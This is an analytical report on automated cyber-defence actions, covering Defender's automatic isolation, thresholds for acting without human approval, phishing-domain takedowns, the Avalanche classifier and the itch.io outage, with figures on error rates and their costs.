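Fully isolating a domain controller, the server that checks log-ins for a whole network, could stop the business. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes a narrower action for such servers, which blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using. Microsoft has also moved towards acting earlier. Its "predictive shielding" restricts powerful accounts whose credentials an attacker has probably obtained, before anyone has misused them.

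Microsoft gives a timeline of how Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, without an analyst taking part. At 09:23:20, two detection engines flagged a legitimate Windows tool that was running an attacker's code. At 09:25:02, Defender selected isolation as the response. It began isolating the computer at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds, including 102 to correlate the alerts and select an action.

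Microsoft, which sells Defender, chose this case and does not compare it with a human response. It also claims that Defender acted before the attacker's second-stage program could establish persistence, the ability to survive a restart. Yet its timeline shows that program running at 09:23:20, after some preparations for persistence. The malicious code had already been running for two minutes before the isolation, which probably stopped the attacker from going further.

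#### The 99% figure

Microsoft says it keeps confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from real use. Confidence here means precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks. Up to one hit in a hundred could therefore be a false alarm, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss. Microsoft itself decides which hits were real, using software and expert review.

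An individual customer could also do worse than 99%. The trackr.live post notes that false positives depend on what is normal on a customer's own network, and that Microsoft has not published a false-positive rate for its wider deployment. A software company, where developers' ordinary work can look like an attack, might see more wrong isolations than an accountancy firm.

#### Exclusions and undo

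Customers can exempt particular users, device groups and network addresses from automated responses, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. Each device group also has an automation level, and at the "semi" levels some or all file remediation needs approval.

These levels are easy to misread because attack disruption still acts without approval at the semi level, according to Microsoft's configuration page. Defender can therefore disconnect a computer even if the SOC requires approval for every folder. To exempt a group of computers, the SOC has to choose "no automated response", which also switches off automated investigation for that group. Opting out altogether requires a support request.

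An analyst can reverse an action by finding it in the history of Defender's Action center and selecting "Undo". Microsoft warns that releasing a device or account too early could let the attacker resume, and recommends finishing the investigation first. A person whose laptop Defender has wrongly isolated may therefore have to wait for an analyst to confirm that there was no attack.

Other software can accidentally undo an action. Some companies run a script that regularly re-enables the accounts of all active employees, and Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

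### A rule for acting without approval

Microsoft's 99% is a single standard for actions with very different consequences. A SOC can derive a separate threshold for each action from its costs. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, L the loss avoided by not waiting for approval and H the harm of a mistaken action. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × L, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × H. The software should act without approval when

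*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × H,

which rearranges to

*p* > H / (H + L).

This has the same form as the formula for deciding which alerts to investigate. It leaves out the disruption caused by acting against a real attack, on the assumption that a person would have approved the same action a little later.

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and L is $20,000:

| Target | H | *p* × L | (1 − *p*) × H | Threshold for *p* | Decision |
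|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $200 | $19,000 | $10 | 1% | Isolate at once |
| Critical server | $500,000 | $19,000 | $25,000 | 96.2% | Wait for approval |

The decision is easy for the laptop but close for the server. If L were $27,000, the software should cut off the server too.

L depends on how long approval takes, so the best policy for the same machine can change with the time of day. Suppose a theft from the server would cost $200,000. During the day a manager answers within ten minutes, and the intruder has a 10% chance of finishing in that time, so L is $20,000. At night nobody answers for four hours, and the chance is 90%. L is then $180,000 and the threshold falls to 73.5%, so the software should cut off the server without waiting.

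A sensible threshold for laptops is well above 1%, because H rises as mistakes accumulate. In the earlier example of a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, 240 had at least a 1% chance of being real. If each concerned a different laptop, isolating all 240 would stop six real attacks and disconnect 234 people for no reason. At $200 each, those mistakes would cost $46,800, less than the $120,000 saved. But a help desk might not cope with 234 disconnected people a day, and employees would soon look for ways around the software. Even so, the rule gives no reason to set the threshold as high as 99%.

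### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, especially for expensive actions. If the software gives a 99% chance that an intruder controls the critical server, the rule supports cutting it off, because the expected benefit of $19,800 exceeds the expected harm of $5,000. But if only 90% of alerts with that score are real, the expected harm is $50,000 and the expected benefit is $18,000. The same overconfidence would not change the decision about the laptop, which the software should isolate in either case.

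Error rates are also hardest to check for expensive actions, because those actions are rare. The rule allows a 3.8% error rate for shutting down the server. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a SOC would need about 77 server shutdowns in a row without a mistake. Few organisations will ever shut down that many critical servers.

Another problem is that the rule treats each machine separately. Suppose an update causes the software to flag a harmless program on 2,000 laptops, with a score of 95% each time. The same error affects every laptop, just as one wrong label affects every alert in a cluster. Wrongly isolating them all would cost $400,000 at $200 each, and probably much more if the help desk's own laptops were among them.

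The 95% is also doubtful here. An intruder rarely takes over 2,000 laptops in the same minute, but a faulty update can easily affect them all. Many identical detections at once are therefore a reason to lower *p*, but software that scores each laptop separately will not do so.

An attacker could deliberately trigger the system into disabling many accounts at once. Enriquez tested this in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, by imitating an intruder on a small network with 18 accounts. The simulated intruder worked through several accounts until Microsoft Defender detected an attack with high confidence. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which made the network inaccessible.

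One test on a small network doesn't show how often this would work against a large company with sensible exclusions. But Defender had correctly detected hostile activity, so 99% precision would not have prevented the lockout. The rule would have failed too, because an analyst would have been very unlikely to approve locking out the administrator. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the function on and exempt particular assets where necessary.

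### How fast intruders move

Recent incident-response figures suggest that L can grow quickly. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between a criminal's first access and their move to another computer. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. When the company introduced the measure in 2018, the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

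Attackers' AI agents may shorten these times further. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike case at an Argentine healthcare organisation. An agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had five credential hashes (scrambled passwords) from the domain controller. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time as a measure.

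KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* says Palo Alto Networks drew on more than 750 investigations and found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports research by the vendor Elastic on 27 infections with password-stealing malware, in which attackers took an average of eight minutes to log in with what they had stolen.

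According to figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time for one criminal group to hand a victim over to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off. The time is so short partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The figure doesn't mean that a defender has 22 seconds to prevent the damage.

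Many intruders are also much slower. Mandiant reported that median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before detection, rose from 11 days to 14. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Waiting ten minutes for approval would make little difference to an attack that had gone unnoticed for that long.

These companies sell detection or response, so they benefit when attackers look fast. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that a person is always too slow. If detection were immediate, a manager who approved an isolation within ten minutes would beat the average breakout time of 29 minutes. The 128 seconds Defender took at QNET would have been too long to stop the fastest breakout.

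Attackers' working hours are a better argument for letting the system act alone. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware launches and 79% of data theft happened outside business hours, when a manager who could approve an action in ten minutes at noon may be asleep. The database break-in at NCSA ran for hours overnight before an analyst cut off the server.

A slow response can also matter more than slow detection. In September 2026, intruders broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, where AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. According to the iXBT article, the team detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 to contain the intrusion. Automatic containment might have saved most of those 28 hours. But ticketing systems normally run on servers, which Microsoft's automatic isolation does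 not cover.

### The argument over autonomy

The strongest advocates of autonomous response tend to be companies that sell it. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, argues that people respond more slowly at night and on weekends, when attacks move just as fast. His company says its AI investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts over a single weekend, each within minutes, but its announcement doesn't give the number of wrong verdicts. Microsoft makes a similar argument about capacity, claiming that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack time.

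Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted by CSO Online, warns that staff in a hurry may pull a computer's power plug, which destroys evidence in its memory, or its network cable, which stops the security team from reaching it remotely. He argues that software isolation stops the attacker while preserving the memory and the team's connection. This is a good reason to prefer software isolation, but it applies equally when a person orders it.

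Some vendors also oppose full autonomy. In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe reports that Dan Petrillo, vice-president of product at the security firm BlueVoyant, thinks AI should support analysts rather than replace them. He argues that the context of an alert is scattered across many tools, and that records may be missing because a firewall update broke the software that reads them. Someone also has to answer for the decision and explain it to senior management.

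The context argument is convincing when people know something the software doesn't, as with the students' tunnels in the study by Banstola and colleagues. An approver might also know that a server is behaving strangely tonight because of a planned migration. But the SOC can add facts that matter repeatedly to the software's data, so the argument should weaken over time for routine cases.

Accountability is harder to automate. If a manager must approve cutting off a server, the company can hold that manager responsible for the decision, and the manager can weigh the interests of people outside the security operations centre. Requiring approval has little benefit, however, if the manager approves every request within seconds. Researchers have seldom measured how well approvers catch mistakes.

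ALittle harm may come from most mistakes and a great deal from a few, which is another argument for approval, but it is better to find the few critical laptops and exempt them from automatic isolation than to require approval for all the others. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrongly isolated laptops controls something vital, and disconnecting it costs $5 million. The average harm from a wrongful isolation then rises from $200 to about $5,200, and the threshold for isolating a laptop rises from 1% to about 21%, so the software should still act at 95%.

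Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic isolation matters most to organisations with too few security staff, but that they must tune and test it carefully. Those organisations may also be the least able to do the tuning.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. SentinelOne lets customers require approval for chosen actions, and Petrillo supports automating routine work. They disagree mainly about disruptive actions, such as isolations and shutdowns. A published count of how many of these were mistaken would be more useful here than more figures on how fast attackers move.

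### Limiting the damage of a mistake

**Approval by asset class.** A SOC can let software isolate laptops while requiring approval for servers, as in the invented playbook. This requires an accurate inventory and a list of the machines the business can't lose for even an hour. The trackr.live post recommends drawing up that list with business managers, because the SOC can't decide alone. Exempt machines need closer human attention, since an attacker who reaches one faces no automatic response.

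**Time-limited isolation.** Microsoft's automatic isolation ends after a set period unless an analyst releases the device sooner. This limits H when nobody notices a mistaken isolation, but it can reconnect a real attacker if the alert has not been reviewed in time. If a SOC can choose the period, it should set one longer than the longest time an alert might wait for a person, including over a weekend.

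Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode before deploying them gradually. A SOC can do the same with its own playbooks. For a few weeks it records what they would have done, and then it enables them for one department. A short trial can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. After 100 isolations with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

A **cap on actions per hour** limits the damage from a mistake. If the software can isolate at most 20 laptops an hour without approval, the faulty update disconnects 20 people in the first hour instead of 2,000, and costs $4,000 instead of $400,000. Real ransomware could spread to more than 20 machines in that hour, so reaching the cap should trigger an urgent call to a person who can lift it. An attacker might also use up the hourly limit with decoys. A cap on laptops would not have protected the administrator in Enriquez's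 test, but a different limit could, such as a ban on disabling the last working administrator account. Enriquez recommends safeguards of this kind, based on an account's privileges and the effect on the whole system.

**Automatic rollback** lets software reverse its own actions when new evidence shows that a suspected threat is harmless. If an analyst finds that the program on the first 20 laptops is harmless, the playbook can reconnect all 20 and stop isolating others. This works only for reversible actions, which is a good reason to quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it. Even reconnecting a laptop can fail. The trackr.live post quotes a warning from Microsoft that an isolated device can't reach Defender's cloud service if all its traffic normally goes through a virtual private network (VPN). Such a laptop might never receive the instruction to reconnect, so a SOC whose staff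 work through a VPN should test reconnection before allowing automatic isolation.

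## How are malicious websites and domains taken down?

A phishing site, a copy of a real website that collects passwords or card details, usually runs on another company's server. Takedown therefore means persuading a company that controls the site to remove it. A mistaken takedown may harm a business with no connection to the SOC, and the SOC can't reverse it directly, as it could if it had isolated one of its own laptops by mistake.

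### From detection to appeal

Several companies keep a website online. A registrar sells the owner a domain name, such as example.com. A registry runs the list of all names with the same ending, such as .com. A host stores the pages. Suppose a bank's customer forwards a text message that links to a fake copy of the bank's log-in page. The takedown might go like this:

1. The bank's security team opens the link in a protected browser and confirms that the page asks for passwords.
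2. Software looks for related sites, such as pages with the same code or domains that someone registered within minutes of the first.
3. The team saves a screenshot, the full address, the time, and the registration and hosting records.
4. It sends this evidence to the host, the registrar or both.
5. The company that receives the report checks it, then removes the page, suspends the domain or rejects the request.
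6. If the owner appeals, the company reviews its decision and may restore the site.

Grouping saves the most work when attackers buy domain names in bulk. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme et al., 2020) describes an earlier detector that relied on this habit. Spammers had registered more than half of spam domains in groups of ten or more, each group at one registrar within five minutes. A shared server address is much weaker evidence that domains belong together, because a cheap host may keep thousands of unrelated sites at one address.

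Evidence can be hard to collect because attackers often show the fake page only to likely victims, a trick called cloaking. Other visitors see an empty page or are redirected to Google. *Indicator of Benignity*, a study by Liu, Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, found that users of a security product cited these signs as proof that a blocked domain was harmless. A screenshot of the fake page helps because a host that opens the link and sees nothing could reject a correct report for the same reason.

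Many registrars have contracts that require them to act on well-evidenced phishing reports, but they still have to decide whether a report is correct. According to Bayer, Maroofi and colleagues, in *Building a Resilient Domain Whitelist to Enhance Phishing Blocklist Accuracy*, registrars and registries often check reported domains by hand and may contact the owner when in doubt, which is slow and expensive.

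### Who can remove a page, and who only a domain

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What else may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Website owner | The page | Nothing |
| Host | The page or the customer's account | The customer's other pages |
| Platform that gives users subdomains | One user's subdomain | That user's other pages |
| Registrar or registry | The whole domain | Every page, subdomain and email address under it |

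A registrar controls only the domain name, so it can't delete a single page. This makes the registrar a poor choice for takedown requests when many people publish under one domain. In 2024, the registrar for the games marketplace itch.io disabled the entire site over a complaint about one user's page.

Attackers often use such shared domains. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of malicious registrations, lists free subdomains and cloud storage among the places where criminals put phishing pages, along with hacked sites and their own domains. Attackers also use the InterPlanetary File System, which can spread copies of a file across many computers, so no single host can be sure of deleting every copy.

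### Hacked sites and fraudulent registrations

A phishing page may be on a domain that a criminal registered for the purpose, or on a legitimate site that a criminal has hacked. Suspending a domain registered for phishing stops the fraud without harming anyone else, but suspending a hacked site's domain also takes down its owner's business. *Distinguishing exploited from malicious domain names using COMAR*, by the Dutch registry's research team, SIDN Labs, recommends that the registry or registrar block a fraudulently registered domain, but that the host or owner clean up a hacked site while its domain stays unblocked.

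Hackers often get into websites through outdated software. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* gives the typical example of a site that was built with WordPress or a similar tool and whose owner has not installed updates. Deleting the phishing page without fixing the weakness lets the attacker put the page back.

COMAR is a classifier that separates fraudulently registered domains from hacked ones. The DNS Abuse Institute counts 38 potentially useful attributes. One of the clearest signs is how much work went into the homepage. In SIDN Labs' *Applying the COMAR classifier to 35k unique phishing URLs*, 71.8% of fraudulently registered domains had no specific web technology on the homepage, while 67.7% of hacked ones used more than six frameworks and plugins. A criminal needs only the phishing page, and every extra plugin on a real site gives hackers another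 possible way in. Neither sign is conclusive, since a small business may have a very plain site.

Estimates of how often criminals hack an existing site rather than register their own domain depend on what researchers count. WhoisFreaks, a company that sells domain data, cites a 2021 study of all kinds of malicious sites, in which 65.6% of those with their own domain were hacked, and a 2025 study of phishing alone, in which criminals had registered 66.1% of the domains.

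The method of classification also affects the totals. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (2026) counts a phishing domain as hacked unless there are signs that an attacker registered it, so its total for hacked domains includes doubtful cases. This is a sensible default for takedown because it protects an owner who may be innocent. A team that is unsure can ask the host to remove the page, which is the right response whether the domain was hacked or registered by an attacker. However, a criminal who owns the domain can quickly move it to another host.

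### Cloudflare's automated handling of phishing reports

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up other companies' websites, and it also hosts some content. Its *Innovating to address streaming abuse* (2025) distinguishes between these roles. Cloudflare can delete content it hosts, but if it stops passing on traffic for a site hosted elsewhere, the page remains on the host's server.

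*How Cloudflare is using automation to tackle phishing head on* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how software took over much of the work of examining phishing reports, each of which investigators used to check by hand. A scanner first opens the reported address and records the page's code and network requests. Machine-learning classifiers assess the page, while other tools check it against lists of known threats. Rules then combine the results to determine whether the page is phishing and suggest an action. The company based these rules on how its investigators had responded to similar reports, so they may repeat past mistakes, as a model trained on analysts' verdicts might.

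Cloudflare acknowledges that some people report legitimate sites by mistake and others do so deliberately to get them taken down. It says its rules allow for this and its system can disregard erroneous reports. Inconclusive cases go to investigators. The scan is also a safeguard, since it should find nothing malicious on a harmless page. It would be less useful if the person reporting the site had first planted a phishing page there. Cloudflare doesn't explain how its rules recognise people who file malicious reports, perhaps because the details would help them.

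#### What the published figures show

Cloudflare reports that its median time to act on phishing it hosts fell from 3.4 days in the first half of 2024 to under an hour in the second half, and was still under an hour in late 2025.

| Half-year | Phishing reports | Reports acted on | Resolved automatically | Actions on own initiative | Appeals and counter notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 143,097 | 34,342 | 37% | 0 | 85 |
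| Late 2024 | 170,390 | 51,859 | 78% | 194,002 | 456 |
| Early 2025 | 131,405 | 40,596 | 62% | 82,498 | 166 |
| Late 2025 | 258,592 | 177,864 | 89% | 237,822 | 840 |

Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for late 2024 counts some reports as resolved even though the company took no action on them. Software resolved 133,102 reports, but Cloudflare acted on only 51,859 in total, so at least 81,243 of the automatic decisions (61%) led to no action. Many of these were probably duplicates, because over a third of all reports concerned content that Cloudflare had already removed or dealt with. Closing duplicates is harmless, but a phishing page stays online if the software wrongly rejects a new report about it.

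Neither the announcement nor these tables give a rate for either kind of error. The nearest substitute is the number of appeals, which was 840 in the latest Cloudflare figures, or about one for every 500 actions if the company counts its own-initiative actions separately from those prompted by reports. The appeal rate can't be read as an error rate, because some appeals come from criminals and some innocent owners never appeal. The tables also don't show how many appeals succeeded.

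The share of reports that led to action rose from 31% in early 2025 to 69% in late 2025. Better reports, fewer duplicates or a lower standard of evidence could each explain the increase, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which did. The counts themselves may also be unreliable, since Cloudflare revised its number of own-initiative actions in late 2024 from 385,385 to 194,002 in the next edition. The company keeps logs of its detections for review, so it could probably have investigators recheck a random sample of automatic decisions and publish the result.

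### Avalanche: dividing the work between software and investigators

The study by Le Pochat and colleagues shows much more clearly who decided what and how often the software was wrong. Avalanche was a criminal service that controlled networks of infected computers (botnets) for 21 families of malware. On 30 November 2016, authorities from 30 countries took it down, making five arrests, taking 260 servers offline and suspending more than 800,000 domains.

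Investigators targeted so many domains because of how the infected computers received instructions. Each computer ran an algorithm that generated a long list of domain names, often based on the date, and tried to contact them all. The criminals ran the same algorithm and needed to register only one name from the list to regain control. But researchers had worked out the algorithms, so investigators could generate the list in advance and block the names before the criminals registered them.

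Some of the generated domain names already belonged to other people. One algorithm joined ordinary words into names such as researchmadness.com. Another made short random names, including arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees"). Some malware also contained the domain names of real sites, such as the car-rental company Sixt's. This malware altered infected computers so that these names led to malicious servers, which helped it get past filters that block suspicious domains.

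Each year, the authorities blocked the domains on the list that nobody had registered, seized those that criminals appeared to have registered, and left legitimate ones alone. After setting aside the domains that security organisations already controlled, investigators had 3,958 to classify by hand in 2017 and 2018. They judged 2,411 of these (61%) to be legitimate, so seizing every registered domain on the list would have affected more innocent owners than criminals.

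#### The features

Investigators lacked the usual clues. All the names came from malware, so a random-looking name did not prove that a criminal had registered it. Grouping domains by registrar and registration date helped little, because the criminals needed few domains and seldom bought in bulk. At least 93.5% of the malicious domains were in groups of fewer than ten. Investigators also had to act before the domains came into use, so they had no malicious activity to observe, and visiting the sites risked alerting the owners.

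Le Pochat and colleagues instead used 36 features that reflect how much an owner has invested in a domain:

| Source | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself | 2 | Length |
| Signs of popularity | 7 | Pages saved by the Internet Archive |
| Security certificates | 1 | Whether the site has a valid certificate |
| Registration records (WHOIS) | 8 | Time between registration and expiry |
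| Observed look-ups of the domain | 11 | Number of look-ups |
| Regular scans of domain settings | 7 | Days on which the domain had an email server |

The two most useful features were the time from registration to expiry and the domain's age at takedown. Legitimate owners tend to keep their domains for years, while criminals usually register theirs shortly before they need them. A criminal could imitate a legitimate owner by registering early and paying for a longer period, but this costs money and gives investigators more time to find the domain.

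#### The 97.6% accuracy

The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees, the same type of model as Sophos's AACT, and tested them on the 2018 domains:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of domains left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Software trained on 2017 data | 84.3% | 0% |
| Same, plus 15% of the 2018 domains labelled by hand | 86.4% | 15% |
| Software trained on 2017 data, with people judging uncertain cases | 97.3% | 29.7% |
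| Both kinds of human help | 97.6% | 33.8% |

The 97.6% is therefore the combined accuracy of software and people. Almost all of the improvement came from giving people the uncertain cases. When people were already reviewing those cases, labelling 15% of the domains in advance added only 0.3 percentage points to accuracy, though it reduced the share of malicious domains missed from 3.5% to 2.6%.

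The accuracy calculation also counts every decision by investigators as correct. Uncertain cases made up about 22% of the domains in the final test. If investigators misjudged one in ten of these cases, the true accuracy would be about 95%.

In 2019, investigators used the system in the real takedown, which covered domain names for the next five years. It cut the number of domains they had to examine by 76.9%, from 5,998 to roughly 1,390. That percentage probably overstates the time saved, since the remaining domains were the hardest to judge. Le Pochat and colleagues did not measure accuracy that year because the system's predictions had influenced the final decisions, which would have biased any comparison.

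#### The cost of each error

In the 2018 test, the combined method wrongly classified 2.3% of legitimate domains as malicious and 2.6% of malicious domains as legitimate. On the roughly 1,200 domains tested, this would have meant about 20 wrongful seizures and 9 missed malicious domains. Although the method was 97.6% accurate, about one in 18 seized domains would have belonged to an innocent owner, because the test included fewer malicious domains than legitimate ones.

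The owner of a wrongly seized domain loses the website and possibly email, and may face a long and opaque process to recover them. A missed domain could let criminals reconnect to infected computers, because the takedown doesn't remove the malware. In January 2020, infected machines at more than two million internet addresses were still trying to contact the Avalanche network. However, the damage from one missed domain is limited, because each domain works for a particular malware family and often only for a few days.

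The researchers aimed for an error rate of 2% in each direction, although the two errors have very different consequences. A stricter target leaves more domains for people to classify. The software could classify 52.5% of domains without help at a target of 1%, but only 35.7% at 0.5%. An authority more worried about wrongful seizures could set a stricter limit for seizing a domain than for leaving it alone. It could also have a person check any domain whose loss would do unusual harm, such as Sixt's, whatever its score.

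Performance dropped most when the researchers removed the registration records. Since 2018, privacy rules have led registries to hide many owners' names and contact details. The two strongest features use only dates, so hiding personal details should reduce performance less than removing the records entirely.

### What researchers have tried since

A later extension of COMAR trains a separate model for each combination of missing features, according to an abstract reposted on NamePros, a forum for domain traders. This develops an idea from the Avalanche study, which used different models depending on which data sources had records for a domain.

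Bayer and colleagues try to prevent false positives with a list of domains that are very unlikely to be malicious. They start with 338 domains of companies that phishers often imitate and add other domains that those companies demonstrably own. For instance, ppbpaypal.com looks like a phishing domain but is harmless, because PayPal won it in a legal dispute in 2022. The resulting list has 17,215 entries. It can protect a well-known company's spare domains, but it won't include the domain of a small local business.

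Many detection systems treat popular sites as safe, using rankings such as Tranco, which researchers compile from several sources. Bayer and colleagues point out that popularity is a poor measure of safety. In May 2023, 465 of Tranco's top 500,000 domains had no owner, so a criminal could have bought one and inherited its reputation.

### Wrongly flagged domains in live use

Liu and colleagues examined how well popularity lists work in practice. Three of the five authors work at Palo Alto Networks, and the data come from an unnamed security vendor. Its detectors flag about 1.6 million new domains a day, and more than 65,000 organisations use the results in their firewalls. The firewalls block flagged sites for those organisations, but the sites stay online for everyone else.

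Customers who think the vendor has flagged a harmless domain can request a correction, which a researcher at the vendor investigates. Liu and colleagues analysed 123,491 such requests from 2019 to 2024. The vendor accepted 121,073 of them (98%), covering 118,093 different domain names. Many involved small businesses that had cleaned up their sites after hackers compromised them, so not all were errors at the time of detection.

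The requests can't provide a true error rate, because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. This also makes it hard to compare detectors. The vendor's detectors for algorithm-generated names flagged about 11 million a day and drew only 1,130 requests in six years. Almost none of those names were registered, so there was usually no owner or visitor to complain, though Liu and colleagues take the small number of requests as evidence of accuracy.

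#### Why popularity lists cover at most about 38%

Liu and colleagues found that only about 38% of the reported domains appeared in any of four public rankings during the study. Roughly half of the reported domains ranked below five million in Google's data on Chrome users' browsing. Extending the vendor's safe list that far would also let through many malicious sites.

Even 38% is an upper limit, because it counts any domain that appeared in any ranking on a single day and assumes that everything under a popular domain is safe. That assumption fails for Weebly, a popular service for building websites. Customers challenged the flagging of Weebly users' sites 2,125 times, but criminals also put malicious pages there.

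The vendor had already used popularity lists to remove popular domains before customers saw the results, so the remaining errors mostly involved less popular sites. The figure therefore does not mean that such lists prevent only 38% of all errors. The study shows that longer lists would prevent few of the remaining errors, but it does not show that the existing lists are useless.

#### Why errors on small sites are hard to notice

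The vendor received only one request each for 97.7% of the wrongly flagged domains, so if it had waited for a second before investigating, it would have ignored nearly all of them. Grouping requests would have saved little work, because the 123,491 requests involved 113,738 separate domains. A SOC can often close hundreds of similar alerts with one decision, but the vendor's researchers had to examine most of these cases individually.

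If each blocked visitor has a 1% chance of reporting the mistake, a site with 1,000 blocked visitors a day would almost certainly produce a report on the first day. A bakery's site with one blocked visitor a week would have a 16% chance of producing a report within 120 days, and the chance would reach 50% only after 69 weeks. The bakery's owner may not notice the block, because the site still works for everyone except the vendor's customers.

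The real delays were also long, with customers reporting about 10% of the errors within a week and half within 120 days. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend running a new detector for more than four months before judging its false positives. That would still miss half of the errors customers eventually report, and all the errors nobody reports.

#### Searching for evidence that a site is legitimate

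Liu and colleagues also built IOBHunter, which uses a language model to look for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate. It searches the web for a page that links the domain to a real organisation, then checks whether a government site vouches for that page, directly or through other trusted sites. It ignores social media, where an attacker could easily plant evidence.

IOBHunter ran for two months in 2025 in a test where it could not change any of the vendor's decisions. It found apparently trustworthy evidence for 6,571 domains. The vendor's researchers confirmed that 4,338 of these were false positives and 2,051 were hacked legitimate sites. In the other 182 cases the evidence was wrong, mostly because the language model had hallucinated it.

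The 4,338 false positives outnumber the roughly 3,400 found through customers' requests in an average two months. The two totals may overlap, and the number of errors may have changed since 2024, but the comparison suggests that many wrongly flagged domains never lead to a complaint.

IOBHunter can't help when a site has little presence elsewhere on the web. Of about 1.07 million flagged domains it checked, 98.5% produced no usable search results. Most of these were probably malicious, but the site of a new or very small business could also produce none.

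## What has gone wrong when remediation ran automatically?

Many wrongly blocked websites go unnoticed, but three larger mistakes can be reconstructed from logs and public statements. In December 2024, the games marketplace itch.io went offline after a company reported a page on the site as phishing. In April 2025, false alerts locked people at many organisations out of their Microsoft accounts. A year later, Microsoft Defender deleted genuine security certificates from some Windows computers.

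Only the itch.io case has a reported link to machine learning, which is that the company that found the page describes its platform as AI-driven. The account lockouts began with an error in how Microsoft handled its own log-in data, and the certificates were deleted because of a faulty detection update. Nothing in the published explanations suggests that clustering or ranking caused either problem. The two Microsoft cases are therefore evidence of the risks of automatic action, whatever kind of software triggers it.

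### itch.io: a whole domain for one page

More than a million games are for sale on itch.io, according to Popverse (2024). One user made a page there about Funko Fusion, a video game based on the toy company Funko's figures. BrandShield, a firm that searches the web for misuse of its clients' brands, reported the page. The site's founder, Leaf Corcoran, described what followed in a post that Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reproduces:

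1. BrandShield sent separate reports of "fraud and phishing" to the site's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname.
2. Corcoran removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies.
3. Linode confirmed this and closed the case. iwantmyname did not reply.
4. Five or six days after the reports, on a Sunday evening, the domain stopped working. Its status in the registrar's control panel had changed to "serverHold".
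5. Corcoran emailed the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no answer and complained on social media.

For several hours, customers could not buy or download games and developers could not upload them. The domain was working again by about 7 am US Eastern time on Monday. The servers kept running throughout the outage, and Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that anyone who typed the site's numerical address into a browser could still reach it.

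#### Who blames whom

Funko said that one of its brand-protection partners had found a page imitating the game's official development site and had asked for only that page to be removed. BrandShield likewise said it had reported a single address, and that the service providers had decided to take down the whole site. Corcoran maintained that the reported page was a fan page with screenshots and links to the official site. He suspected BrandShield of calling it phishing, instead of filing an ordinary copyright or trademark complaint, to get a faster response. GamingOnLinux (2024) objects that the phishing report was more than the simple takedown request Funko described, and Techdirt could find no explanation for the phishing label.

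The registrar's version contradicts Corcoran's more directly. iwantmyname told the games site Polygon that it had restored the domain after the owner "finally responded to our notice", Game World Observer reports. Khan's *taken down by Funko's Brandshield AI-powered IP protection software* transcribes posts in which itch.io said, during the outage, that the registrar had ignored its response. Both accounts could be true if Corcoran's first reply never reached the person or system that handled the notice.

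BrandShield's defence is weaker than it sounds. To satisfy a request about one page, a registrar must either persuade the owner to act or suspend the whole domain, and a firm that sends takedown requests for a living should know this.

#### What is only suspected about the automation

Corcoran wrote that he was "assuming" nobody at the registrar had closed the ticket and that an automatic system had therefore disabled the domain after some number of days. In its quoted statement, the registrar neither confirmed nor denied this. An employee who saw an unresolved fraud report could have made the same mistake. Of the standard domain status codes, "serverHold" is normally set by a registry and "clientHold" by a registrar, so the .io registry may also have been involved.

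BrandShield's use of AI is almost as unclear. The company said its platform "detects potential threats and provides analysis", which leaves open whether a person checked the report before it went out. PC Gamer quotes BrandShield's website as listing images of logos and products among the things a client should monitor. A fan page will naturally contain both. A phishing page differs in trying to collect passwords or payments, which a person could have checked for in a minute or two.

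A deadline for replies is reasonable, since a criminal can ignore a registrar's notice. The registrar's simplest safeguard would have been to open the reported address again just before suspending the domain. By Corcoran's account the page had been gone for days, so doing so would have prevented the outage even if BrandShield had been right about the phishing. Because criminals use cloaking, the registrar should also ask the host or the firm that reported the page to confirm that it is gone before closing the case.

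### Microsoft Entra: false alerts and real lockouts

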